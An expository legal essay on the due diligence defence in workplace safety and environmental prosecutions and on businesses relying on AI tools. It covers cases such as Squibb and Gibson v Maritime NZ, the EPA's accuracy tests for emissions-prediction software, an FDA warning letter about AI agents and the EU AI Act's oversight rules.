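Before builders refurbished a London school in 2012, a specialist firm, Redhill Analysts, surveyed it for asbestos. Squibb, a demolition subcontractor, then knocked down parts of the building that still contained asbestos. The main contractor had assured Squibb that all the asbestos in its work areas had been identified and removed. The prosecution argued that Squibb should have read the survey report for itself, because the report's caveats showed that the survey was inadequate.

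The Court of Appeal's *Squibb Group Ltd, R v* (2019) records that Squibb's employees were at best equivocal about whether they had examined the report. Squibb also argued that reading it would have made no difference. Much of that argument concerned a table of areas to which "access was required". The prosecution read the table as a list of places the surveyors had not entered, where builders should presume there was asbestos, while Squibb, supported by an expert witness, read it as a list of places that had been surveyed.

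The jury convicted Squibb of failing to protect its own employees but acquitted it of failing to protect other people, such as teachers and children. The Court of Appeal held that both verdicts could stand. Squibb's employees had breathed in far more dust than anyone else. Squibb had also reduced the risk to others by working in the school holidays, putting up plastic sheeting and taking rubble out by the fire escape. The jury could therefore have decided that the company had done enough to protect other people but too little to protect its employees, who faced the larger risk.

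The trial judge said Squibb had relied on "false and lazy assumptions" based on word of mouth. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction but, according to Cedrec's *Asbestos fine slashed on appeal* (2019), cut the fine from £400,000 to £190,000.

Hiring the specialist was not enough either. In *R v NPS London Ltd*, a companion case in the Court of Appeal, the company managing the project admitted failing to recognise deficiencies in the survey it had ordered. A client should notice which rooms the surveyor did not enter, even if it knows less about asbestos than the surveyor does.

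AI tools make this mistake easier to make. A manager might ask a language model to summarise a long asbestos survey and get a summary that reports the findings accurately but omits the table of unvisited rooms. An image classifier may mark some photographs as unreadable, while the manager's report gives only the number of passes and failures. In both cases the expert or the tool disclosed the gap, but the business lost the warning before anyone could act on it.

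### Trusting reports of safe work

Senior managers in large organisations often see only reports that other people have carried out the checks. Anthony Gibson, the former chief executive of the Port of Auckland, was in that position. Under New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act, company officers must exercise due diligence, and the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they failed to do so, whereas the English and Canadian defence puts the burden of proof on the defendant.

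The port had a rule that nobody should come within three container widths, about 7.3 metres, of a working crane. On the night shift, some of the workers who secured containers on ships often ignored it. In the early hours of 30 August 2020, a falling container killed one of them, Pala'amo Kalati, who was inside the exclusion zone.

The High Court of New Zealand's *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (2026) describes how the port monitored compliance with the rule. Supervisors made at least one or two checks each shift and recorded them in a software system called PortSafe. The checks were ineffective, and PortSafe did not show how often workers broke the rule. Gibson's own report for June 2020 listed 13 observations of these workers on the day shift in May and eight on the night shift.

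In March 2019 a report to the board warned that its table of incidents was probably "not reflective of actual events" because staff were not reporting enough. A manager twice proposed reorganising the crews, which would have allowed closer observation, but senior staff refused both times. Gibson did not hear of the first proposal, but the courts found that he must have known of the second.

Gibson argued that he was entitled to rely on his safety staff and the port's systems. Justice Gault accepted that executives may rely on others when that is reasonable, and that a chief executive need not know every detail of the work. But Gibson needed a proper basis for believing that workers followed the rule. The judge drew on the distinction between work as planned and "work as done", meaning what people actually do. He held that a reasonable chief executive would have sought better measures of what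 was happening at night.

He praised Gibson's commitment to safety and the many improvements Gibson had introduced, but thought overall good conduct could not excuse an unreasonable omission. Maritime NZ's *High Court dismisses Tony Gibson appeal* (2026) confirms that the court upheld Gibson's conviction and sentence, which included a fine of NZ$130,000.

Two recent Australian prosecutions under similar laws ended in acquittals for officers who had relied on managers responsible for safety. Justice Gault saw no conflict with Gibson's case, because each case depended on its own facts and Gibson had been on notice that the port struggled to monitor actual work. He also warned courts against judging with hindsight.

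The judgment does not establish that PortSafe was unreliable. The prosecution never obtained PortSafe's records, and Justice Gault noted that the trial judge had not found it unreasonable to rely on the software as such. The weakness was in the observations that people entered. A factory has the same problem if its dashboard shows that an AI tool scanned every packet, but nobody checks whether staff removed the packets it rejected.

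### How often the defence succeeds in Canada

OHS Insider's *OHS Compliance Takeaways from the 2025 Due Diligence Scorecard* counts the reported Canadian workplace safety cases in which a court or tribunal ruled on due diligence. Employers won none of 21 in 2023, four of 22 in 2024 and five of 21 in 2025, a total of nine out of 64 (14%).

Even the count of five wins in 2025 overstates employers' success. One was the acquittal of an individual worker, not an employer, and in another the appeal court overturned the convictions but ordered a new trial. The figures also combine prosecutions with appeals against administrative penalties, which made up at least 11 of the 21 cases in 2025. Nine of those appeals were before the same British Columbia tribunal.

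One of the losing companies had scored 96% in its most recent safety audit and held a Certificate of Recognition for its safety programme. An inspector saw one of its workers about 16 feet up on roof trusses with no fall protection. The tribunal upheld a fine of $12,902 because the company produced only one training record, little evidence of supervision and no records of corrective action. An audit score is evidence about the system the auditor examined, so it could not show what supervision this worker had received.

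These cases are a selected sample, so the 14% is not the chance that a careful business would succeed. A business whose precautions work may never appear in court, and officials may decide not to prosecute one with a strong defence. Nottingham City Council tells traders that its officers consider their precautions and diligence before making that decision. This keeps good defences out of the sample and lowers the success rate in it. Guilty pleas raise the rate by removing many of the weakest defences. Interpaving and the Port of Auckland both pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on whether either had been diligent.

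It is hard to know which effect is larger. The courts' reasons for rejecting the defence are more useful than the success rate. Courts repeatedly cited missing training, poor supervision and a lack of records.

### How an AI tool compares with a human delegate

Lord Diplock's conditions for relying on a supervisor have fairly close equivalents for software. Choosing the tool corresponds to selecting a manager, setting it up for the job corresponds to training, and someone still has to monitor its work. However, the people in these cases also had legal duties and could notice things outside their instructions. A business that replaces them with an AI tool may have to provide for both in some other way.

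AI tools compare best on competence. Sudbury judged its contractor partly on 40 earlier projects, while a business can test an AI tool on thousands of items before relying on it. But those results may not hold after an update, whereas a contractor usually keeps its experience from one project to the next.

Lack of expertise may justify a small importer's reliance on a vendor that knows far more about detecting faults in X-ray images. It is a weaker argument for a bakery that uses a language model to check its own recipes for allergens, because the bakery probably knows its ingredients better than the vendor does. The bakery also decides when to use the tool and whether to override it, so it cannot argue, as Sudbury did, that somebody else controlled the work.

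According to OHS Insider, the drilling company Transocean blamed a crane operator in a 2025 Newfoundland case but lost because its procedures did not specify how close the operator could get to a load before calling for a signaller. A shop would leave a similar gap if it told a language model to reject "suspicious" proof of age without explaining what that means, leaving the model to interpret the word. The shop could not then argue, as the coal merchant did, that its delegate had deliberately disobeyed a clear order.

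People can also raise doubts about things nobody asked them to check. Work at the London school stopped when a Squibb employee, inspecting the space above a suspended ceiling, found a large clump of asbestos in a building his company believed was clear. A classifier that outputs only "pass" or "fail" cannot give such a warning, but a language model can if the business gives it enough information and a way to reach someone with authority to stop the work.

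Software may be better than people at reporting unwelcome facts. Social pressure among the crew helped explain why workers at the Port of Auckland broke the crane rule, and such pressure would not affect a camera system. But an alarm protects people only if someone responds to it. In another British Columbia case, a worker ignored a carbon monoxide alarm because he thought it was a drill, and the fumes killed a man on another floor. The contractor in charge lost its appeal despite its extensive training and policies.

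The largest difference between people and AI tools is that people can be held accountable. Clement could have been prosecuted, and the coal driver was prosecuted. The risk of prosecution gives people a reason to take care, and courts can punish the person at fault while acquitting a careful employer. Nobody can prosecute or dismiss software in any meaningful sense. Lord Diplock also explained that a "default" means a failure to do something the law or a contract requires, but an AI tool has no such duties.

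A business can partly fill this gap by making a named employee responsible for testing the tool, reading its alerts and suspending it when necessary. If that employee skips the tests, the business can argue, as Tesco did, that the offence was due to another person's default. The argument will succeed only if the business trained and supervised the employee and allowed enough time for the job, which it has not done if the employee must approve 3,000 results an hour.

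## Environmental cases and approved emissions-prediction software

Pollution often starts out of sight, such as in a buried pipe or at a contractor's dump, so companies charged with it tend to argue that they relied on a report, an inspection or an alarm. Canadian courts have decided several such cases under the general due diligence defence. American air pollution rules instead set tests that software must pass before a plant can use its predictions in place of direct measurements.

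### The refuse site in Sault Ste. Marie

In November 1970 the City of Sault Ste. Marie hired Cherokee Disposal and Construction to dispose of all its refuse and to provide the site, labour and equipment. The site bordered Cannon Creek and had freshwater springs that had once fed the creek. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, Cherokee buried the springs under other material and piled the refuse on top, covering each day's layer with sand or gravel. The steep mound came within 20 feet of the creek and polluted it. A court convicted Cherokee, and the province also prosecuted the city.

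The first judge acquitted the city because it had nothing to do with the disposal work and Cherokee was an independent contractor. The Supreme Court did not treat either fact as decisive and sent the case back for a new trial. Justice Dickson held that a defendant is responsible if it "can and should control the activity" at the point where the pollution occurs. A defendant that had a contractual right to step in but failed to do so will normally have committed the prohibited act. If the contract gave it no such right, the court looks at the other circumstances.

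Dickson compared a householder who pays a local business to collect rubbish with a large corporation that hires a small, inexperienced contractor to dispose of industrial waste nearby. The householder probably hasn't caused or permitted the pollution if the collector tips the rubbish into a river, but the corporation is in "an entirely different position". A city is even less able to blame its contractor, because it can control the work through by-laws as well as the contract.

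A factory might pay a vendor to run leak-detection software remotely. If the contract lets the factory see the alerts and stop the pumps, it clearly has control. Leaving those rights out would be a poor way to avoid liability, because the court can look beyond the contract, and the factory would have to explain why a careful business gave up the power to stop a leak.

The University of British Columbia lost a case of this kind over a 2014 repair to its ice rink. A refrigeration contractor's mechanic poured an ammonia solution into a storm sewer, and investigators found about 70 dead fish in a creek downstream. The university argued that it had relied on a specialist. But its chief engineer, who had no training in storm drains, was there, refused to let the mechanic use an indoor drain and allowed him to use the storm sewer. Although the contractor was the expert on ammonia, the university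 was better placed to know where its drains led. The buyer of an AI tool often has similar local knowledge.

### Directors who relied on reports

*R. v. Bata Industries* (1992) concerned a shoe factory in Batawa, Ontario, that kept liquid chemical waste in drums in an open storage area, according to a case study from the University of Waterloo. The drums leaked into the ground. Judge Ormston convicted the company because it had no proper system to prevent this, and then considered three directors individually.

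Thomas Bata, who headed the international group, visited the factory only once or twice a year. He had put an experienced manager in charge and had responded when people brought problems to him. The judge held that he could rely on this system unless he learned it was failing, and acquitted him. Douglas Marchant, the company's president, visited about once a month and had been told about the drums. Keith Weston ran the factory. The judge convicted both men and fined them $12,000 each. Stranz, in *Case Comment* (1993), writes that the judge held three directors liable, but the judge convicted only Marchant and Weston.

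The judge also said that directors in general should review reports on environmental compliance, and may reasonably rely on reports from the company's officers, consultants, lawyers or "other informed parties". He said they must react immediately and personally once they have notice that the system has failed.

An environmental manager who uses an AI tool to prepare a report and checks the result is still an informed party. It is less clear that a director could rely on a dashboard that nobody had reviewed, since the judge was describing people who knew something about the subject. No dashboard could justify someone in Weston's position ignoring leaking drums that he could see for himself.

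Ignoring the reports would not protect a director either. In 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal ruled on the conviction of the mine president whose earlier appeal had partly succeeded. According to Mondaq's *Officer and Director Liability for Environmental Offences Confirmed on Appeal*, the prosecution does not have to prove that a director knew about the specific events behind the company's offence unless the statute requires it.

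### Hidden corrosion and unexplained leaks

Fuel leaked from underground pipes at a facility owned by the forestry company MacMillan Bloedel. Microbes had damaged the pipes in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The trial judge accepted that the company honestly believed the pipes were sound, but found the belief unreasonable. In 2002 the British Columbia Court of Appeal disagreed and accepted the defence of mistake of fact. The court asked whether the company could have foreseen this particular leak, so the general risk that fuel might contaminate the ground was not enough to defeat the defence.

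If a pipe leaks after an AI inspection tool found no damage, the company could argue that the result gave it a reasonable belief that the pipe was sound. The argument would be much stronger if somebody had tested the tool on the kind of damage that caused the leak.

The same court had been stricter with Imperial Oil two years earlier. Liquid waste from one of the company's refineries failed a toxicity test because it contained a petrol additive that was harmful to fish. Neither the supplier's safety data sheet nor any published research mentioned this danger. Imperial Oil tested its waste more often than its permit required and had a programme for assessing risks. The majority still upheld its conviction, partly because a large company with access to experts could easily have tested the additive. One judge dissented, calling this "a standard of perfection".

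The two decisions are hard to reconcile completely. One difference is that a simple test would have revealed the additive's danger in Imperial Oil, whereas MacMillan Bloedel had no reason to look for unusual microbial damage. Buyers of AI tools will often be closer to Imperial Oil's position, because they can usually test a tool easily themselves.

Petro-Canada had a gasoline spill after a pipe failed for an unknown reason, and the trial judge decided that the company could not establish due diligence without proving the cause. In 2003 the Ontario Court of Appeal held that it could, and ordered a new trial. But Mondaq's *Courts Give Further Direction on Due Diligence* explains that an accused that cannot identify the cause must show that it took all reasonable care to avoid every foreseeable cause. An accused that can identify the cause may need to deal with only that one.

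This gives a business a strong reason to keep records of an AI tool's inputs and outputs. Suppose a leak detector misses a leak. The sensor might have failed, an update might have changed the model, or an employee might have silenced the alert. A business with good records might be able to show that the sensor failed, and then have to defend only how it maintained its sensors. Without those records, it would have to defend its handling of the sensor, the update, the staff and any other cause it could have foreseen.

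### The alarm on the *Marathassa*

On 8 April 2015 a cargo ship, the *Marathassa*, spilled fuel oil into Vancouver's English Bay. The National Observer (2019) put the spill at 2,700 litres and reported that the ship had been operating for only three weeks. The ship had alarm sensors to detect fuel in the compartment that housed its pipes, but some of the bolts holding the sensors were loose or missing. Fuel leaked out of a tank through gaps around the sensor housings, entered the compartment and escaped to sea through a defective valve. The alarm should have sounded, but the court inferred that it may have been working only intermittently.

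According to *R. v. M/V Marathassa* (2019), a lawyers' summary of the ruling, the British Columbia court acquitted the ship on every charge. The ship itself was the defendant because its owners had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. The crew had regularly tested all the alarms on the voyage to Vancouver and had investigated and reported any that sounded. They had also measured the fuel in the tanks and found no sign that any was missing. Outside surveyors had approved the ship's design, and its safety management system had passed an external audit. The judge held that badly installed alarms and debris in a valve were "simply not foreseeable" on a new ship.

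The crew succeeded even though their tests had not revealed the fault. The fuel measurements helped because they did not depend on the alarm. A plant that uses AI to detect leaks could similarly compare the fuel it buys with the fuel it burns, although a small leak might escape both checks, as one did on the ship.

The ship's newness favoured the defence, since the owners had chosen a highly regarded builder and had no reason to expect loose bolts after three weeks. A new AI tool, by contrast, deserves less trust in its first weeks, because nobody has yet seen how it performs with the plant's lighting, sensors and staff. A court could reasonably expect the most testing during that period. The ruling is also a trial decision that depended heavily on its facts, and other judges do not have to follow it.

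### The British waste defence

Section 33 of the Environmental Protection Act 1990 makes it an offence to deposit controlled waste without the required authorisation. Controlled waste covers household, industrial and commercial waste, as a law report in Estates Gazette explains. The accused can use the usual due diligence defence. A separate defence covers emergency deposits made to avoid danger to human health, provided the accused did what was reasonably practicable to minimise the pollution and gave the regulator the details as soon as it reasonably could.

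The due diligence defence in section 33 has no third-party limb and no special test for relying on information. Suppose a skip-hire company uses cameras and an image classifier to decide which site should take each load. If the classifier mistakes asbestos sheets for plasterboard and a driver leaves them at a site with no permit for asbestos, the company has to defend its whole system. A prosecutor would probably ask whether anyone had checked with the customer what was in the skip, since asking takes little effort and a camera above a full skip shows only the top layer.

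A company charged under a different pollution law may have no such defence. The Independent's *Pollution by company unaware of faulty piping* (1994) reports that the Court of Appeal upheld a dairy products company's conviction under the Salmon and Freshwater Fisheries Act 1975 for polluting a river, although the company had not known that its piping was faulty. MacMillan Bloedel was acquitted on similar facts in Canada.

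### Gauges, herring and official tests

In *R. v. Gould*, an experienced lobster fisher had measured his catch but was still caught with undersized lobsters. He could not establish due diligence because nobody had certified his gauge against those of Canada's fisheries department. Ronda Vanderhoek describes the case in Ingelson's *Environment in the Courtroom*, a collection of essays on environmental prosecutions. She also discusses *R. v. Arbuckle*, a case about short herring. Canadian regulations let a boat keep short herring caught by accident, up to 10% of the number of longer ones, based on at least four samples of 50 or more fish. An appeal court treated these provisions as a due diligence defence written into the regulations, and convicted the fishers because they had offered no evidence of diligence.

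Gould's mistake was to trust an instrument that nobody had compared with an accepted standard. The herring rules, by contrast, set out in advance how fishers should check their catch. American rules on predicting air pollution both require a comparison with an accepted standard and specify how to carry it out.

### How emissions-prediction software works

Many power stations and factories must show that the gases leaving their chimneys stay within legal limits. A plant can install instruments that measure the gases continuously. Where the rules and any necessary approvals allow, it can instead use a predictive emission monitoring system (PEMS), which estimates emissions from other readings, such as temperature and fuel flow. Some of these systems use neural networks trained on past readings from the plant.

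The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the tests for these systems in *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009). At the time, no federal rule required plants to use one. The specification is still in force and appears in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. It covers models based on "linear or nonlinear regression analysis", which is broad enough to include neural networks, though it doesn't name them.

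Before the main test, the plant must describe the system's design and identify its inputs, normally at least three. It sets a minimum and maximum value for each input, and these limits together form the "operating envelope". It must support the limits with evidence, such as data from the system's development, and explain how the seasons and weather affect the predictions. If the model is based on regression, the plant must make the training data available. The plant must complete all training before the test begins, so that it cannot adjust the model to fit the test results.

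### Comparing predictions with measurements

The main test compares the system's predictions with measurements taken in the chimney by an approved "reference method". EPA's *Performance Specification 16* requires tests at low, middle and high operating levels. The low level must be at most half the maximum load, and the high level at least 80%. A plant that uses the system only to report excess emissions needs at least nine test runs, three at each level. One that uses it to show continual compliance with a limit needs at least 27, nine at each level. Each run takes at least 21 minutes with the usual sampling method.

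The result is a figure called relative accuracy, although a lower figure is better. To calculate it, the plant subtracts the prediction from the measurement in each run. It then adds the average difference, ignoring any minus sign, to an allowance for uncertainty and divides the total by the average measurement:

relative accuracy = (average difference + allowance) ÷ average measurement

The allowance is *t* × *s* ÷ √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, *n* is the number of runs and *t* comes from a statistical table. For nine runs, *t* is 2.306.

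Suppose nine runs measure an average of 150 parts per million (ppm) of a pollutant and the system predicts an average of 144 ppm. The average difference is 6 ppm. If the standard deviation of the differences is also 6 ppm, the allowance is about 4.6 ppm and the relative accuracy is (6 + 4.6) ÷ 150, or about 7%. The limit is 10% for emissions above 100 ppm, so the system passes. If the standard deviation were 12 ppm, the average prediction would be just as close, but the relative accuracy would be 10.1% and the system would fail.

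The allowed error rises to 20% for emissions between 10 and 100 ppm. Below 10 ppm, the average difference cannot exceed 2 ppm. When emissions average less than half the legal limit, the plant divides the error by the legal limit instead of the measured average, which makes the test easier for cleaner plants. This makes sense if the test is meant to show whether a plant is breaking the law, because an error matters less when emissions are far below the legal limit.

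A plant can also carry out extra runs and leave some out of the calculation, up to three for the nine-run test and up to three at each level for the 27-run test. Dropping the worst results would make a system look better than it is, but the plant must report the rejected runs too, so the regulator can see what it left out. A business testing an AI tool on faulty packets should likewise keep the results it decides not to count.

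### The statistical tests

Systems used to show continual compliance must usually pass three further tests:

- **Bias.** If the average difference at the middle level is larger than the allowance for uncertainty, the plant must correct later predictions. In the first example above, 6 ppm is more than 4.6 ppm, so the plant would have to raise its predictions by about 4%, even though the system had passed the accuracy test.
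- **Variance.** An F-test compares how much the predictions and the measurements vary at each operating level. If they differ by more than chance would normally explain, the system is unacceptable.
- **Correlation.** Across all three levels, the correlation between predictions and measurements must be at least 0.8, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

The last two tests prevent a system from passing only because it is right on average. A model that predicted 150 ppm every time could have a small average error at a plant whose emissions varied around 150 ppm, but it would never detect an increase. The specification waives the correlation test if the plant cannot vary its emissions enough for it. It also waives all three tests at an operating level where emissions are very low.

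### Checks after approval

Passing the initial test does not settle the matter, because sensors wear out and plants change. The specification requires these continuing checks:

| Check | Frequency | What the plant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor check | At least daily | Look for faulty readings in every input |
| Short audit | Each quarter without a full audit | Compare predictions with at least three 30-minute measurements |
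| Full audit | Yearly | Complete at least nine runs at the normal operating level and meet the original accuracy limits |

For the daily check, the plant could compare two sensors that should give the same reading. Some systems replace a failed sensor's reading with an estimate, but the plant needs permission to use these estimates. In the short audit, the average prediction must be within 10% of the average measurement for emissions above 100 ppm, with looser limits at lower levels. A plant that passes every audit in its first year and the next full audit can replace the quarterly audits with a single mid-year audit. If it later fails an audit, it must return to quarterly audits.

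The rules are strictest when a plant operates outside the conditions for which it tested the model. If any input falls outside the operating envelope, the plant cannot use the resulting predictions to show compliance, even if they are accurate. The system must also detect the out-of-range input and alert the operator. A plant tested at 80–100% of its capacity needs a new test before it can rely on the system at 50%, and it can burn only fuels that the testing or training covered.

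The plant must also repeat the initial certification after a failed audit, or after a change that could significantly affect emissions, such as an ageing turbine or new pollution controls. It has 60 operating days or 180 calendar days to do so, whichever comes first.

### What approval does and doesn't settle

Unlike most due diligence law, these rules give a plant a measurable standard that it can meet before anything goes wrong. The plant can calculate whether its PEMS passes, while a shop selling knives online has to guess how low a miss rate makes a system "likely to prevent" sales to children.

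The specification approves a way of measuring emissions and contains no defence for a plant that exceeds its limit. If the limit is 100 ppm and an approved system predicts 120 ppm, the prediction is evidence against the operator. The 10% accuracy limit does not permit the plant to emit 10% more, so the specification does not excuse the excess if the system predicts 95 ppm when the true figure is 105 ppm. In a country with a due diligence defence, such as Canada, the operator could use its audit results as evidence of care, but it would still have to explain what it did to control the pollution as well as measure it.

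It would not be safe to rely on the same number of tests for other AI tools. Like Golden Wonder's filling machines, an emissions model makes small errors all the time, so 27 comparisons provide a good deal of information about its accuracy. But under the sampling formula used for the toys in *P M Supplies*, a classifier that caught glass in all 27 test packets could still miss it in about 10% of contaminated packets.

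The operating envelope is also harder to define for photographs than for temperatures. A plant can tell that 900 degrees is above a limit of 850, but no single number shows whether a new packet design is too different from those in the training data. A food business could instead list the designs, camera positions and lighting it has tested, and have a person check anything else. For a language model that reads safety documents, the list might cover document types and languages, though an unusual sentence in a familiar type of document could still cause an error.

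## What regulators, law bodies and scholars say about relying on AI

Most AI tools have no official accuracy test like the one for emissions software, so a business has to work out from more general statements what a regulator or court would expect. The regulators, lawyers and scholars who have written on the subject agree that a business stays responsible for what it does with an AI tool's output, but they disagree about whether somebody has to look at each output before the business uses it.

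### A drug maker and its AI agents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. In October 2025, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found insects, leaves and filth in several areas of its site. According to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), sent the following April, the company said it had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, its procedures and the master records that govern how staff make and check each batch.

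The FDA complained that the company had not reviewed the documents to make sure they were accurate and met the rules. It also complained of "overreliance" on AI. Purolea had distributed drugs without first doing process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug that meets its specification. When the investigators pointed this out, the owner replied that she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent "never told" her. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, the FDA wants an authorised person from the company's quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

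A warning letter is an agency's allegation, not a court's ruling. The FDA threatened legal action, such as seizing products, if Purolea did not deal with the violations, but the company had already stopped production. The letter is also weak evidence that AI caused the company's problems. Purolea had released drugs without testing each batch for microbes or reviewing the batch records, and companies were failing to do these checks long before they had AI agents.

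The review the FDA wants might not have caught the missing validation. A reviewer can spot a wrong temperature in a procedure, but will notice a missing requirement only if they already know about it or compare the document with the regulations. The owner could have read every page the agents wrote and still not have heard of process validation. The FDA's other recommendation, to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, addresses this problem more directly.

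In the same letter, the FDA criticises Purolea for relying on its suppliers' certificates of analysis, which report the results of tests on an ingredient. The FDA objected because Purolea had not tested the ingredients' identity itself or established, at appropriate intervals, that the suppliers' tests were reliable. It did not object to certificates as such. Some of the ingredients were at high risk of containing a contaminant that has killed people.

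### Waiting to be told

The owner's explanation resembles one that the Supreme Court of Canada rejected in *Lévis v Tétreault*, the 2006 case on officially induced error. In April 2002 police stopped a Quebec company's vehicle, whose registration had expired. An employee of the registration agency had told the company to expect a renewal notice about 60 days before the expiry date. The agency sent one in January but left out the apartment number, which it had on file, and the post office returned the notice. The trial court acquitted the company, but the Supreme Court convicted it because it had done nothing but wait for the notice.

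The court heard Louis Tétreault's case at the same time. He had also expected a notice, in his case about his driving licence, and had confused the licence's expiry date with the date payment was due. He could not point to any attempt to check. The court said the lower courts had mistaken passivity for diligence, because people have a duty to find out what the law requires of them.

The company had a better excuse than Purolea's owner, because an official had promised the notice and the agency's mistake kept it from arriving. Its defence of officially induced error still failed. That defence requires the accused to have considered the legal consequences of its conduct and relied on an official's reasonable but wrong advice about the law, and this official had only described the agency's usual practice. An AI agent's silence is an even weaker excuse, because no official has promised that the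 agent will mention every legal duty.

Advice from a knowledgeable person who is not an official does not excuse a mistake either. In one Quebec case, a man with a deer-hunting licence hunted on a friend's land, in an area where the rules did not allow it. The Court of Appeal held that reading the regulation and its map would have revealed the mistake. According to a passage reproduced in the Revue de droit criminel, excusing errors induced by a friend with special knowledge would create a new defence to a great many regulatory offences. A language model is legally in the friend's position, however much information it can give about drug regulation.

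Mondaq's *Passive reliance on fellow director is insufficient for due diligence defence* describes a similar result in a financial case. The trial judge thought Mr Descheneaux had acted reasonably in relying on a more experienced fellow director. The Quebec Superior Court disagreed and held that passive reliance on another person is not enough, "however competent" that person is.

Businesses that take active steps to comply may eventually get some relief. vLex's *Regulatory Offences* reports that the Supreme Court, in *La Souveraine*, showed some openness to a defence based on the complexity of the rules, but left the question for a later case. A business would have the best case for this defence if it asked a model about a difficult rule, checked the answer against the regulation and official guidance, and still got it wrong. At present, that business would probably be convicted, and its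 efforts would matter only at sentencing.

### What Britain's workplace safety regulator expects

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Great Britain, says the 1974 Act applies to AI as it does to any other technology, because the Act sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them. An employer must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety, and then reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. The controls should also cover cyber security. HSE has not told employers to have a person approve every AI output. It calls its approach proportionate and hopes that employers will in time manage AI as a routine risk rather than a novel one.

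HSE has set no acceptable miss rate and no minimum amount of testing, which gives employers freedom but little certainty. It plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27. Until then, employers have to justify their own choice of controls.

HSE has some evidence of how employers use AI. For *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected examples from HSE staff and from an anonymous online survey in late 2024. After removing duplicates, complaints about AI and wish lists, they had 247 uses in 14 sectors. The largest specific group, about a quarter, was tools that write health and safety documents such as risk assessments. Computer vision made up 10% and driver monitoring 9%. A third fitted none of the researchers' main categories.

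One respondent used GPT-4, a language model, to write safety documents with "more than 90% accuracy", and said that managers rigorously analysed every document and used the tool only for low-risk work. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the respondent counted. If it meant that one statement in ten was wrong, a risk assessment containing 30 statements would have about three errors, so the managers would have good reason to check it. Another respondent used cameras to detect missing protective equipment and traffic violations. Supervisors reviewed the alerts, and the respondent worried most that people would trust the AI to replace supervision.

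Other respondents reported requiring a person's approval for safety-critical outputs, keeping a separate safety system that did not use AI, and shutting equipment down automatically when something went wrong. Respondents also worried that workers would lose skills and ignore alarms that sounded too often. For nearly a quarter of the computer vision uses, the type of AI was recorded as "don't know". An employer that does not know how a camera's software works can still test the camera, but will find it harder to foresee when it might fail.

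The survey cannot establish what the average employer does, let alone what a reasonable one would do. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn, nobody checked the answers, and employers with poor controls had little reason to describe them. The tools have also improved greatly since 2024. A defendant could cite the survey to show that its controls were familiar in industry, but not that they were enough.

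### Negligence and duties that stay with the business

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), the group of judges and lawyers mentioned earlier, issued a legal statement on unintended harm caused by AI. The statement covers English private law, which governs matters such as an injured person's claim for compensation, but not criminal offences or the due diligence defence. It does not bind the courts even in private cases, although Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

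An employer is normally liable when an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of work, a rule known as vicarious liability. The UKJT concluded that the rule cannot make a business liable for the acts of AI itself, because AI is not a person who can commit a legal wrong. The business can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

Some duties, which lawyers call non-delegable, stay with a business whoever does the work. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is also non-delegable. According to Mishcon de Reya, a business with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.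 An employer might therefore have to compensate a worker who was injured because a camera system failed to detect them, yet still defeat a prosecution by proving that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

Most other claims would depend on negligence. The court would ask which AI the business used and how it was tested, whether the business took reasonable steps to choose it, and whether using AI for the task was reasonable at all. Industry guidance and expert witnesses would help the court decide. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* quotes the UKJT's warning that professionals should investigate a system before using it for clients, especially one from an "untested provider", and test whether it suits the task. The UKJT also warns that a professional who does not oversee the system's outputs is "likely to be found negligent".

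The UKJT's account of oversight can cover different things. Mandagere explains that a lawyer might fail to exercise oversight by not reviewing a particular output before sending it to a client, or by not identifying and dealing with the risk of errors in the system. The second failure concerns the system as a whole, so the UKJT has not committed itself to requiring lawyers to review every output.

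These tests would help a court decide what a careful business does with AI, but under *Pinch a Pound* they cannot replace the words of a criminal statute. The burden of proof also differs, because a person suing for negligence normally has to prove it.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further and written human oversight into law. Its AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under Article 26, a business that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these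 systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their outputs and stop them.

The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. It comes close only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This specific requirement suggests that the legislators thought other kinds of oversight could be enough for other uses.

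None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Act will not apply directly to products under the EU's Machinery Regulation, but that the European Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation.

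Many compliance tools will probably fall outside the high-risk category. A classifier that looks for glass in biscuits is not on the Act's list of stand-alone systems, although a camera system that monitors how employees behave may be. A British or Canadian court would not apply the Act to a local factory, but a prosecutor could cite Article 26 as an example of what a careful user does. The delay does little to weaken that argument, because giving a trained person the authority to switch off a faulty tool was a sensible precaution before the Act existed.

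### Clearing every output or checking the system

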